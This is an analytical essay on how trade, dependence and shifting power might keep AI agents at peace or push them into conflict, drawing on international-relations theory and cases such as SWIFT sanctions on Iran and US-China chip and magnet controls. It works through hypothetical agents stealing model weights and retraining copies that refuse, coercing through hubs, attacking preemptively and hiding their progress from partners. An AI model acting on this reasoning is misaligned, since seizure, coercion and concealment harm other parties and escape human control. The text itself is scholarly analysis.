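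Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open model GLM-5.2 with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier that had the same score. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model already scored 60.

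Other evidence suggests longer leads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months as of October 2026. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. In the worked example, the buyer would then gain about 8 a year from twelve annual discoveries instead of 4.

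These lags are only a rough guide to L. Developers of open models can use closed models, read what their makers publish and perhaps train on the closed models' answers. A serious conflict could end this access and make catching up slower. But an agent with as much computing power as the leader might catch up faster than most open developers do.

### Knowledge that can refuse to work

An agent that can't buy or copy knowledge might try to seize it. A common argument is that seizure works badly against advanced economies, because much of their wealth lies in what people know, and people can flee or refuse to work. Stephen Van Evera argued at the end of the Cold War that such economies also need a free flow of information, which an occupier has to suppress.

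Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, treated the shift to knowledge-based economies as one of four changes that had made conquest less profitable. The others were the geographic spread of production, the growth of alliances between firms and easier foreign investment. He thought none of the four was decisive alone and limited his conclusion to the most advanced countries.

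Brooks was partly answering Liberman, who had found that ruthless occupiers could profit from industrial societies. He objected that Liberman had studied only countries that invaders had conquered and tried to exploit. France in 1940 may have been easy to exploit for some of the same reasons it was easy to defeat, and nobody knows how profitable an occupied Britain would have been. Brooks also doubted that the Soviet Union had gained from controlling Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report that shocked the Soviet premier put the subsidy to its allies there at $17 billion a year. These are good reasons to distrust Liberman's average result, but few cases remain to test whether a knowledge economy in particular resists exploitation.

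Much of this protection may disappear when knowledge is stored in a model's weights. Romer distinguished a design from the ability to add, which is tied to a human body. A person who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. An AI agent's skill isn't tied to a body in this way. An occupier needs a chemist's cooperation every day, but a thief that has the weights of a model trained in chemistry can run as many copies as it has processors for. If a copy refuses to work, the thief can restore the original file and try different instructions, or retrain it.

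A thief that stole a model capable of research, rather than a single design, could make later discoveries itself and would then have no reason to come back to the victim for more. The speed of its research would depend largely on its computing power, so it would still depend on whoever supplied its chips.

An agent could make its weights harder to exploit by encrypting them and keeping the key in hardware that erases the key if tampered with. It could also keep some of its know-how in tools and records elsewhere, so that a stolen copy of the weights would be less useful by itself.

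Unlike a seized power station, stolen knowledge remains available to the victim. In later work, Romer noted that Du Pont could still use its secret process for making Lycra after someone had allegedly stolen it. Copying weights may leave the two agents with more in total, in which case it isn't a conflict by the earlier definition. But the victim loses its lead and perhaps its customers, and it may be willing to fight to prevent that. If the theft succeeds, the thief also has less to lose by attacking later.

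### Agents too far apart to ship goods

Agents near each other can trade machines and energy as well as knowledge, but agents around different stars might have little except knowledge to exchange. Krugman (2010) is an economist's half-serious article, written in 1978, about trade over such distances. *Paul Krugman...space colonist?* (2013) explains Krugman's rule for the interest on cargo. A trader could have bought a bond instead, so the cargo must earn interest for the whole journey, measured by clocks on the planets, provided the planets are at rest relative to each other.

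Suppose the other star is four light years away and a ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light. The journey takes 40 years, so at 5 per cent interest the cargo has to sell for seven times what it cost. Getting each kilogram up to that speed takes at least 125 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 12,000 American homes use in a year. A message arrives in four years and needs far less energy. It seems reasonable to guess that most goods wouldn't be worth shipping, though Krugman didn't claim that only information would be worth sending.

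Distance also reduces the value of information. A discovery that takes D years to arrive helps the receiver only if finding it independently would have taken more than D years. The trade is then worth n × (L − D) × v a year. At four light years, a four-month lead is worth nothing, and a ten-year lead is worth only as much as a six-year lead between neighbours.

Some leads could last that long. Each agent can observe things near its own star that the other can't see, and some computations may be so large that doing them twice would be wasteful. Two identical agents could divide such work and send each other the results. Mathematical proofs would suit this arrangement, because checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it.

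The agents would probably have to exchange information for information, and each could cheat by going silent. If they were four light years apart, the other side would notice after four years, and the messages it had already sent would keep arriving for another four. The cheat would therefore receive eight years of discoveries without sending any. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, an agent is better off staying honest only if what it gives up by contributing is worth less than about two-thirds of what it receives. At 100 light years, a cheat would receive 200 years of discoveries, and the threshold falls to about 0.004 per cent.

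Trade in knowledge has some hope of lasting because an agent that makes discoveries for its own use can share them without losing them, using little more than the energy needed to send a signal. But if that agent attacked its trading partner, it would lose only a stream of messages, and the energy of a captured star would last for billions of years. Distance would probably do more than trade to prevent the attack. Sending a fleet takes as much energy per kilogram as sending cargo, and on a 40-year journey between stars four light-years apart, the defender would see the launch after four years and have 36 years to prepare.

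## What happens when one agent depends more than the other?

An agent that needs its partner more than its partner needs it has a reason to keep the peace, but it may also have to do what its partner says. Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a party able to stop trade has power over a partner that would lose more from the break. That power is greatest over partners that gain a lot from the trade and can't easily find other trading partners.

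His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany often paid more than the world price for the region's crops, which made it harder for farmers there to find an equally good buyer elsewhere.

A seller can gain influence in the same way by charging less than it could. If it charges the most the buyer will pay, the buyer gains nothing from the trade and so loses nothing when it stops. A lower price gives the buyer something to lose, which the seller can threaten to take away by ending the trade, but the seller gives up that much profit.

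The economist Barry Eichengreen writes that Hirschman's book "sank like a stone" in 1945 and that its ideas have recently come back into use. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), David Yang and Ernest Liu tested some of Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

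### Who can hold out longer?

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye divided dependence into two parts. Sensitivity is what a party loses before it has time to adjust, and vulnerability is what it still loses after adjusting as well as it can. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a rise in its price. But if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

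Suppose agents A and B buy different services from each other, and the trade stops.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly loss while looking for a substitute | 6 | 2 |
| Time needed to find one | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Weekly loss after that | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total loss after 4 weeks | 12.2 | 8 |
| Total loss after a year | 17 | 56 |

Agent A is more sensitive and Agent B is more vulnerable. A loses more in any break that lasts less than about six weeks, so B could win a dispute that A has to settle this month. If A can withstand the first two weeks, its position relative to B improves as the break continues.

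Even when B depends more on the trade than A does, A's threat to cut it off may not be worth carrying out. Suppose A wants a concession worth 30 and would have to cut B off for a year to get it. A would lose 17 and B would lose 56, so the cut-off is worthwhile for A only if the chance that B gives in is above 57 per cent. If B would lose 30 by conceding, it should concede rather than lose 56. But if B expects A to demand another 30 later, conceding would mean losing 60 in total, and B should refuse the first demand. A therefore has to persuade B both that it will cut off the trade if B refuses and that it will make no further demands if B agrees.

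AI agents may be able to replace a software supplier within minutes. If so, they are barely vulnerable to losing one, even if each second without it is very damaging. They would still have to wait for an electrical transformer or a shipment of chips.

### How a network comes to depend on a few hubs

Hirschman looked mainly at what two partners could do to each other, as did Keohane and Nye in this example. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at networks in which many parties connect through a few hubs. They argue that such networks tend to become more centralised as they grow, even though nobody designs them as instruments of power.

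Agents can come to depend on a single hub partly because a service is often worth more when more people use it. Suppose each partner an agent can reach through a payment system is worth $1 a year to it, and one system has 100 users while another has 60. A newcomer will choose the smaller system only if it is cheaper by more than $40 a year, and each newcomer who joins the larger one widens the gap for the next. Hubs also learn from the traffic they carry. Once a hub dominates, a competitor can't displace it just by being better, because many users would have to switch at the same time.

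A government with legal or physical control over a hub can then use it in two ways. It can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could observe every inmate. It can also keep an opponent from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use also requires suitable laws and institutions at home. They point out that the United States can make internet companies hand over information but has no comparable means of ordering them to cut other countries off.

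Keohane and Nye expected these imbalances to shrink as more hubs appeared. The internet has so far fitted Farrell and Newman's view better. Its engineers designed it to route around blockages, but 97 per cent of the traffic between continents runs through roughly 300 cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. But Farrell and Newman limit their claim to the short and medium term and exclude commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. An agent that buys copper or sunlight-hours from one of fifty suppliers doesn't depend on a hub.

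### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. In the early 1970s a New York bank, now Citibank, was building its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about having to rely on it. To avoid this dependence, a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it had become a much larger hub than the one its founders had wanted to avoid, serving some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

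The United States first used SWIFT for surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia and searched them for payments to terrorists. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT later stopped using its US data centre to store messages between European banks, so the US government had to negotiate an agreement with the European Union to keep seeing them.

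In March 2012, European sanctions adopted under heavy American pressure forced SWIFT to disconnect Iran's main banks. Foreign customers then found it hard to pay for Iranian oil even where they could still legally buy it. Iran adapted by accepting gold from Turkey and rupees from India, but its oil exports roughly halved. In 2015 it agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and SWIFT reconnected the banks the next year.

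In a talk summarised in NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, Newman credits SWIFT's use in sanctions with bringing Iran to sign the nuclear deal. It surely helped, but Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and in 2013 Iranians elected a president who favoured negotiation, so nobody can say how much SWIFT's use contributed.

In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again. This time Iran didn't give in, and it enriched more uranium than the agreement allowed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Like B in the worked example, Iran had made concessions to get relief and then faced a new demand, so it had little reason to believe that another concession would end the demands.

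The sanctions also hit European companies that traded with Iran. Farrell and Newman, in *Introducing a New Paper on ‘Weaponized Interdependence’* (2019), cite a report that urged Europe to create financial channels outside US control and to retaliate against American companies. Britain, France and Germany set up such a channel, called INSTEX, in 2019. Few companies would risk their American business to use it, and it completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023. Russia and China have done more to build alternatives. Russia started its own messaging system after Western politicians proposed removing it from SWIFT in 2014, and China opened a payment system for its currency in 2015. Neither comes close to replacing SWIFT, but both gave Russia other options when Europe disconnected several of its largest banks in 2022.

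### Chips against magnets

The United States and China have each used a chokepoint against the other. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The American company Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the US government banned sales of those to China too. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, an even weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China.

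In the same month, after steep American tariff increases, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and of magnets made from them. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and carmakers need the magnets for motors and sensors. By May, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. The United States answered by restricting exports of chip design software, among other goods. The two governments agreed in June that China would approve licences faster and the United States would lift those restrictions. In July the United States also allowed exports of the H20 again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the deal on magnets.

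In October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed control over goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. After he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The United States lowered its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

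The difference between sensitivity and vulnerability explains much of this. A carmaker runs out of magnets within weeks, but chips that China already owns keep working for years, so China's threat had a faster effect. Over a decade the advantage may reverse, because building mines and magnet factories is probably easier than matching the lithography machines that only ASML sells.

Both sides have used the time to adapt. Chinese companies trained models on the slower chips, rented processors abroad and bought smuggled ones. When the H20 became available again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, to create demand for domestic chips. The US Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

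Japan's experience suggests this kind of adaptation is slow. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for mines elsewhere and built up stocks. Over the following decade, it reduced China's share of its supply from around 90 to around 60 per cent. Japan was therefore still exposed when China restricted exports to it of goods with military uses in January 2026.

These threats took the place of other economic threats, mostly tariffs, and there is no sign that either government would otherwise have used force. But they produced bargains within months, and each side could hurt the other enough that neither could dictate terms.

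### Which hubs would AI agents share?

AI agents already depend on hubs. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply more than half of the world's cloud computing, and they can suspend a customer's account within seconds. An agent with copies of its files elsewhere could restart on another company's machines if that company had free processors and was willing to serve it.

An agent's dependence on its model can be much deeper. Many agents consist of instructions, memory and tools built around a model that another company runs. That company can read everything the agent sends to the model and can stop the agent from thinking by cutting off access. The agent can then switch to another model, but it may make different decisions, and its partners might not regard it as the same agent. An agent that holds its own weights avoids this problem.

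Payment and identity services would resemble SWIFT most closely, since they become more useful as more agents use them. A payment service can see who buys what from whom. A service that certifies agents' identities could do even more damage, because withdrawing an agent's certificate would cut that agent off from every partner that requires one, including partners that have no quarrel with it. The earlier remedies for cheats who change their names need such a service or something like it, so they would also create a chokepoint.

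An electricity company learns little about a data centre except how much power it uses. But the company can stop every agent in the building by cutting the power, and a new connection to the grid can take years.

Human firms control nearly all of these hubs today, and governments have authority over the firms. If agents ran the hubs, a hub's operator could also be a party to a dispute.

### OpenAI and Cursor

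A recent dispute over access to models shows how such a threat can unfold, though it involved firms rather than AI agents. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, making an OpenAI customer part of an OpenAI competitor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced two weeks later that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

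OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as turning model access into a way to compete, which would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

The cut-off never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its advanced Astra models. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and what they produce.

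The companies have published too little to tell who conceded more, so we can't conclude that the threat won OpenAI better terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI space in its data centres. If those guesses are right, each company had something to offer that the other didn't want to lose.

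Cursor was also less dependent than an agent with only one model would be. Its users could have kept using OpenAI's models through their own accounts, and it offered other companies' models too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for months. That work began before OpenAI's notice, but the notice would have given SpaceX another reason to finish it. Both sides in the dispute also had a contract and access to courts, which two AI agents might lack.

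### Does coercion replace violence or prepare for it?

A cut-off destroys less than an attack, the coercer can reverse it, and it leaves the target able to negotiate. It can still do as much harm as a conflict, even though it involves no fighting, sabotage or seizure. If a strong agent can get what it wants by withholding a service, it has less need to use force, and the weaker agent may accept a bad bargain rather than fight and lose. In the earlier bargaining example, the dependent side gave up half of what the trade was worth to it in return for a lower risk of war.

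But a dependent agent has a strong reason to become less dependent. Suppose B can keep a standby supplier for 10 a year, which would reduce its loss from a cut-off from 56 to 15. This is worth doing if the chance of a cut-off in the coming year is above 24 per cent. A can then extract at most 15 from B by threatening to cut it off. But the two agents would now lose 32 between them from a break instead of 73, so trade does less to keep them from fighting. A stockpile has much the same effect while it lasts. In the worst case, an agent that expects to be cut off may attack first.

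A dependent agent's backup supplier can also serve other agents, including one that is planning an attack and wants to secure its supplies. A boycott works only if the attacker can't get what it needs elsewhere, and it is easiest to enforce at a hub that many agents rely on. Each time the hub's owner uses it as leverage in an ordinary dispute, users have more reason to build alternatives, which make the hub less useful for punishing a real attack. Russia's preparations after 2014, for example, somewhat weakened the sanctions of 2022.

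The balance between the two effects depends on how long a substitute takes to build. INSTEX failed and Japan still buys most of its rare earths from China, so states' fear of coercion has reduced their dependence only slowly. AI agents could duplicate software, models and perhaps payment systems much faster than states can build new mines. A threat to withhold these would probably work once or twice before the targets had alternatives. Control of chips and electricity would give a coercer more lasting power, and cutting them off would also do the most damage.

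### Several suppliers, hostages and neutral hubs

The simplest protection against coercion is to buy from several suppliers. An agent that divides its purchases equally among ten suppliers loses only a tenth of its supply when one refuses to sell. But it also has less reason to keep the peace with any one of them. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found this for states with many trading partners. The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because ten model companies could all rely on the same cloud provider, and nearly all model companies use chips made by TSMC.

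Another remedy is to make the stronger side more vulnerable. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson explained how partners can support an exchange by giving each other hostages, meaning assets that the giver will lose if it breaks the agreement. In the worked example, A gains 30 from a successful threat but loses 17 by making it. If B also holds a hostage worth 20 to A, which A would forfeit by making the threat, A loses 37 in total, more than it gains.

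A good hostage is valuable to the giver but nearly worthless to the holder, who might otherwise invent a reason to keep it. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and should therefore hand over the uglier one. He also discusses Canadian oil firms that supplied each other in different regions, so a firm that cheated in one region risked losing its supply in another.

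An AI agent can't use a copy of itself as a hostage, because it loses nothing if the holder deletes the copy. Forfeiting money would be a loss, but the holder would gain just as much by keeping it. Two agents might instead place some of their processors in each other's data centres and lock them so that they run only with the owner's key. Each could then destroy the other's processors but not use them. This would work only while the owners still needed those processors, and it would be a poor safeguard if the holder could break the lock.

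A neutral hub could spare agents the choice between relying on a rival and building everything twice. SWIFT shows how hard it is to keep a hub neutral. Its members owned it jointly and chose its location with care, but it still had to obey the governments that had authority over its offices, data centres and largest members.

Agents could try to build a hub that nobody can misuse alone. Encryption could hide the content of payments from the operator, which would weaken the panopticon effect. The hub could also require seven of nine independent parties to approve before it excluded anyone. An agent with a private grievance would then struggle to find seven supporters, but a proven attacker could still lose access. The nine would have to be independent, which is hard to verify if one agent can pose as several. Whoever controlled the hub's building and power supply could still shut it down for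 everyone.

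## What happens when agents improve fast and expect to need each other less?

Trade restrains an agent only if the agent expects the trade to continue. The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory of war on this point in a 1996 article and his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). A state that depends on a partner has good reason to keep the peace while it expects the trade to last. If it expects the partner to cut off trade, it may attack, even when trade is at its peak.

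Copeland's example is a state that produces 100 units on its own. Trade raises this to 110, but the state specialises in order to trade, so if its partner later cuts it off, output falls by 25, to 85. In Copeland's view, liberals count only the 10 units gained from trade, and realists count only the 15 units the state could lose from its original 100. Jack Snyder's review essay, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, describes realists as equating interdependence with vulnerability, which states may try to escape by seizing what they need.

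Suppose peace is worth 110 to the state if trade lasts and 85 if it ends, while a war for resources would leave it with 95 on average. If the state thinks trade will last with probability q, peace is worth 85 + 25q, so it keeps the peace when q is above 0.4. With the same current volume of trade, peace is worth 105 at q = 0.8 but only 90 at q = 0.2, where the state attacks. A state that had never traded would have 100 and no reason to fight for 95, so in this example the earlier trade created the motive for war.

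McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, review Copeland's book and print his reply. Patrick Shea objects that a state could undo its specialisation and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals might have grown to 120 or 130 by then, which matters to a state that fears for its survival. Benjamin Fordham argues that the theory is really the liberal argument about opportunity cost, stated correctly, because what a state loses by fighting was always the trade it expected to have. He seems right, which makes the theory more a correction to the usual argument than a rival to it.

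Monteiro and Debs (2018) complain in *An Economic Theory of War* that Copeland doesn't trace expectations to objective features of the international system. For AI agents, one such feature would be a partner's progress towards self-sufficiency. An agent could expect to lose a customer that isn't hostile to it, because the customer will soon be able to do the work itself. How far the agent's output would then fall depends on what it had given up, since a skill is much easier to restore than a chip supply.

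### Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914

Japan's attack on the United States is Copeland's most detailed case. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US government froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Japan had enough oil in stock to last two years at most. According to Copeland, its leaders thought the economy might eventually recover, but they expected the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own oil, to overtake Japan in the region first. They tried three rounds of diplomacy and turned decisively to war only in late November.

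Shea points out that a theory about expected losses should predict an attack before the embargo, but Japan attacked four months after it. Copeland replies that states try to restore trade before they fight, which is plausible while they still have oil. But he agrees with Shea that Japan was determined to attack somewhere, either north into the Soviet Union or south. In Copeland's reading, Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviets while they were fighting Germany. The case is therefore better evidence that trade expectations influenced whom Japan attacked than that they caused it to go to war. Restoring trade between the United States and Japan would also have endangered a third party, the Soviet Union.

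Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces Japan's war with America to army officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan had to control its own resources. Their campaign in China was meant to achieve this, but it used up oil and steel that Japan had to buy from America, and it turned America against Japan. On this account, the search for self-sufficiency led to the cut-off that Japan feared. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) describes leaders who doubted that Japan could win but would not take responsibility for backing down. Copeland holds that domestic politics "hardly ever" matters in such decisions. Fordham answers that it may have determined who made them, since assassinations had helped to remove more cautious men.

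Germany before 1914 is harder to fit to the theory. Its exports had roughly doubled since 1900, but Copeland argues that its leaders expected Britain, France and Russia to close their empires to German trade. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes was more optimistic, predicting in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's elite wanted expansion for its own sake and hoped victory would strengthen their position against the socialists at home.

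German generals also had a military reason to hurry. Russia was rebuilding its army and railways and expected to finish in 1917, and in the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged a war before then. Fear of losing markets and fear of a stronger Russia were both reasons to fight soon, so it is hard to tell from this case which one mattered, though the documents contain clearer evidence of the fear of Russia.

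### Why a declining agent may attack first

Fearon explains the generals' problem as a failure of commitment. Russia might have liked to promise that, once stronger, it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But once it had that strength, Russia would have pursued a more aggressive policy, because Austria-Hungary would have had little choice but to accept it. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the problem did make them more willing to risk a war.

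In a two-period example of the problem, a rising agent and a declining agent dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow, and both care about tomorrow as much as today. A war today settles who gets the prize on both days. The rising agent would win a war with probability 0.2 today and 0.9 tomorrow, and fighting subtracts 0.1 from each side's payoff.

If the declining agent fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Fighting tomorrow would bring it 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so its rival can then take everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, less than fighting now, so the declining agent attacks.

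Both agents could do better than war. War gives the rising agent only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it would gain from a deal that left it with 0.4 and gave its rival 1.6. But it would have to hand over 0.6 tomorrow, when nobody could force it to. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like a guarantee that the deal will be kept, but know it would be worthless once the rising side dominates. Fearon adds that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack tomorrow, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept then.

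Suppose the agents also gain a total of g from trade each day until a war ends the trade. Today the rising agent can hand over all of g along with the prize. Tomorrow it can keep all of g by changing its prices or demanding payment for peace. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + g to the declining agent, so trade prevents the attack only if today's g is at least 0.5. Tomorrow's gains don't help, however large they are, because the declining agent won't receive any of them.

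A rule that still binds the stronger agent tomorrow would change this.

| What the rule guarantees the declining agent tomorrow | Value of waiting | Daily trade needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + g | 0.50 |
| Half the gains from trade | 1 + 1.5g | 0.33 |
| All the gains from trade | 1 + 2g | 0.25 |
| Half the gains and a quarter of the prize | 1.25 + 1.5g | 0.17 |
| Half the prize | 1.5 + g | 0 |

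The rule has to stop the stronger agent from recovering the money another way, such as by threatening war. A rule that can do that could probably also protect part of the prize, and the last row requires no trade.

These figures also assume that the stronger agent can dictate terms. If the weaker agent could instead keep everything beyond what its rival would get by fighting, it would get 0.2 + g tomorrow, and a g of 0.15 would be enough.

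*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition that covers this case. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. If war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is too large. Adding trade worth another tenth of the prize in every period raises the limit to 22 points. Trade helps more here than in the two-period example because Powell's condition assumes the declining side gets the best terms its rival would accept.

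### When both agents keep improving

Goldstein expects large power shifts between humans and AI systems for three reasons. AI improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, it sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and it may come to improve itself. Humans would be the declining side. But two AI agents could both improve, and their odds against each other would stay the same if they improved at the same rate.

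The agents could also take turns in the lead, as the makers of AI models often do, which is dangerous. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.7, the lead changes hands every period, and war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize. By attacking, the leader can expect to gain 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the prize for good. Its rival can do the same next period. If both are patient, each will keep the peace only if it expects at least 0.63 from doing so. Together they need 1.26, but there is only 1 to share, so trade would have to add 0.26 in every period to satisfy them both. Two agents that were always evenly matched could each expect only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from war, so they could agree to peace without any trade.

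Leads in AI are shorter than leads between armies. Russia's military programme was planned to take about three years, whereas the best open models trail the best closed ones by months. In 2026, Salib and Goldstein took the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as a sign that progress was "if anything, accelerating". But a better model doesn't directly improve an agent's odds in a war, which would also depend on its chips, its power supply and how well it had protected them, all of which change more slowly.

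It matters whether power shifts gradually or in jumps. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs have no obvious compromise over an AI right to self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power to the AIs. Finland had a similar worry in 1939, when it refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected further demands.

Yet in a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, concessions of this kind never lead to war if each one changes the odds only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side always slightly prefers conceding to fighting. Powell calculates that if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a single concession would have to shift the odds by at least 11 points to cause a war. Two AI agents might therefore be able to agree on small, frequent improvements. The main danger would be an upgrade that brought an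 unexpected ability, such as a way into the other's systems. The weaker agent in Fearon's model can also end up with very little without being attacked.

### How a known date can undo cooperation

Self-sufficiency can cause conflict before it arrives, if both agents know when to expect it. Suppose that each year two agents each choose whether to trade or attack. If both trade, each gets 10. If one attacks while the other trades, the attacker gets 25, the other gets nothing, and the relationship ends. If both attack, each gets 5. Both know that one of them will become self-sufficient after year 10, and that trade will then stop.

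In year 10, neither agent has any future trade to protect, so both attack and get 5. In year 9, an agent that trades can expect 10 that year and 5 the next, which is less than the 25 it could get by attacking immediately, so both attack. The same reasoning applies to year 8 and every year before it, so they attack in year 1 and get 5 each, instead of the 100 each would have gotten from ten years of trade.

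Cooperation can survive if the agents are uncertain when they will stop needing each other. If there is always the same chance that the current year is the last year of trade, and neither agent will know in advance, trading is better than attacking as long as that chance is at most 40 per cent. If the agent that becomes self-sufficient finds out first and attacks in its last year of trade, its partner faces more risk but will still trade if the chance is below about 36 per cent.

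This works only if the agents can never be sure that the current year is the last. If both know that self-sufficiency will come between year 8 and year 12, they know that trade can't outlast year 12. They will attack in that year if trade lasts until then, so cooperation unravels backward from there, as before.

The argument also requires each agent to be sure that the other reasons in the same way. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that players may cooperate until close to a known end if each thinks the other might simply return cooperation. AI agents that had read each other's code might lose this doubt, which helps sustain cooperation.

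Nobody can yet say when AI agents will become self-sufficient. Salib and Goldstein report that the head of OpenAI expected human-level AI before 2029, the head of Google DeepMind gave it a 50% chance by 2030, and a survey of AI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Physical self-sufficiency would also require robots and chip factories, so its timing is even less certain. But the uncertainty will shrink as self-sufficiency gets closer, because rivals can see a chip factory being built. An agent might hide its progress to keep its partners cooperative, but that would bring back the problem of private information.

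### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the logic of preventive attack to states. It argues that if one state races to build an AI that could dominate all others, its rivals will disable the project first, because they are in danger whether that state keeps control of the AI or loses it. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try for domination.

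*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* interprets the proposal as a response to a commitment problem. Other countries could accept a rival having a superintelligent AI if the rival could guarantee to share its benefits and leave them alone. The rival can't guarantee this, because an AI that powerful may leave other countries with no way to punish the rival.

Such a threat could in principle prevent the attack in the two-period example. If it keeps the rising agent's chance of winning at 0.2, the declining agent can count on at least 0.7 tomorrow and has no need to attack today. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that most large, rapid power shifts come from decisions to arm, and that a rival can deter those decisions if it can see them.

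The rival has to detect a rising agent's improvements quite reliably, however. A rising agent that holds back gets 0.3 tomorrow. One that improves in secret gets 1 if nobody notices, or 0.1 if its rival finds out in time and attacks. It will therefore hold back only if the chance of discovery is above 78 per cent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellites can reveal a data centre's size but not the algorithms it runs, so a state would need spies inside the project. With worse information, states might also sabotage projects that posed no threat.

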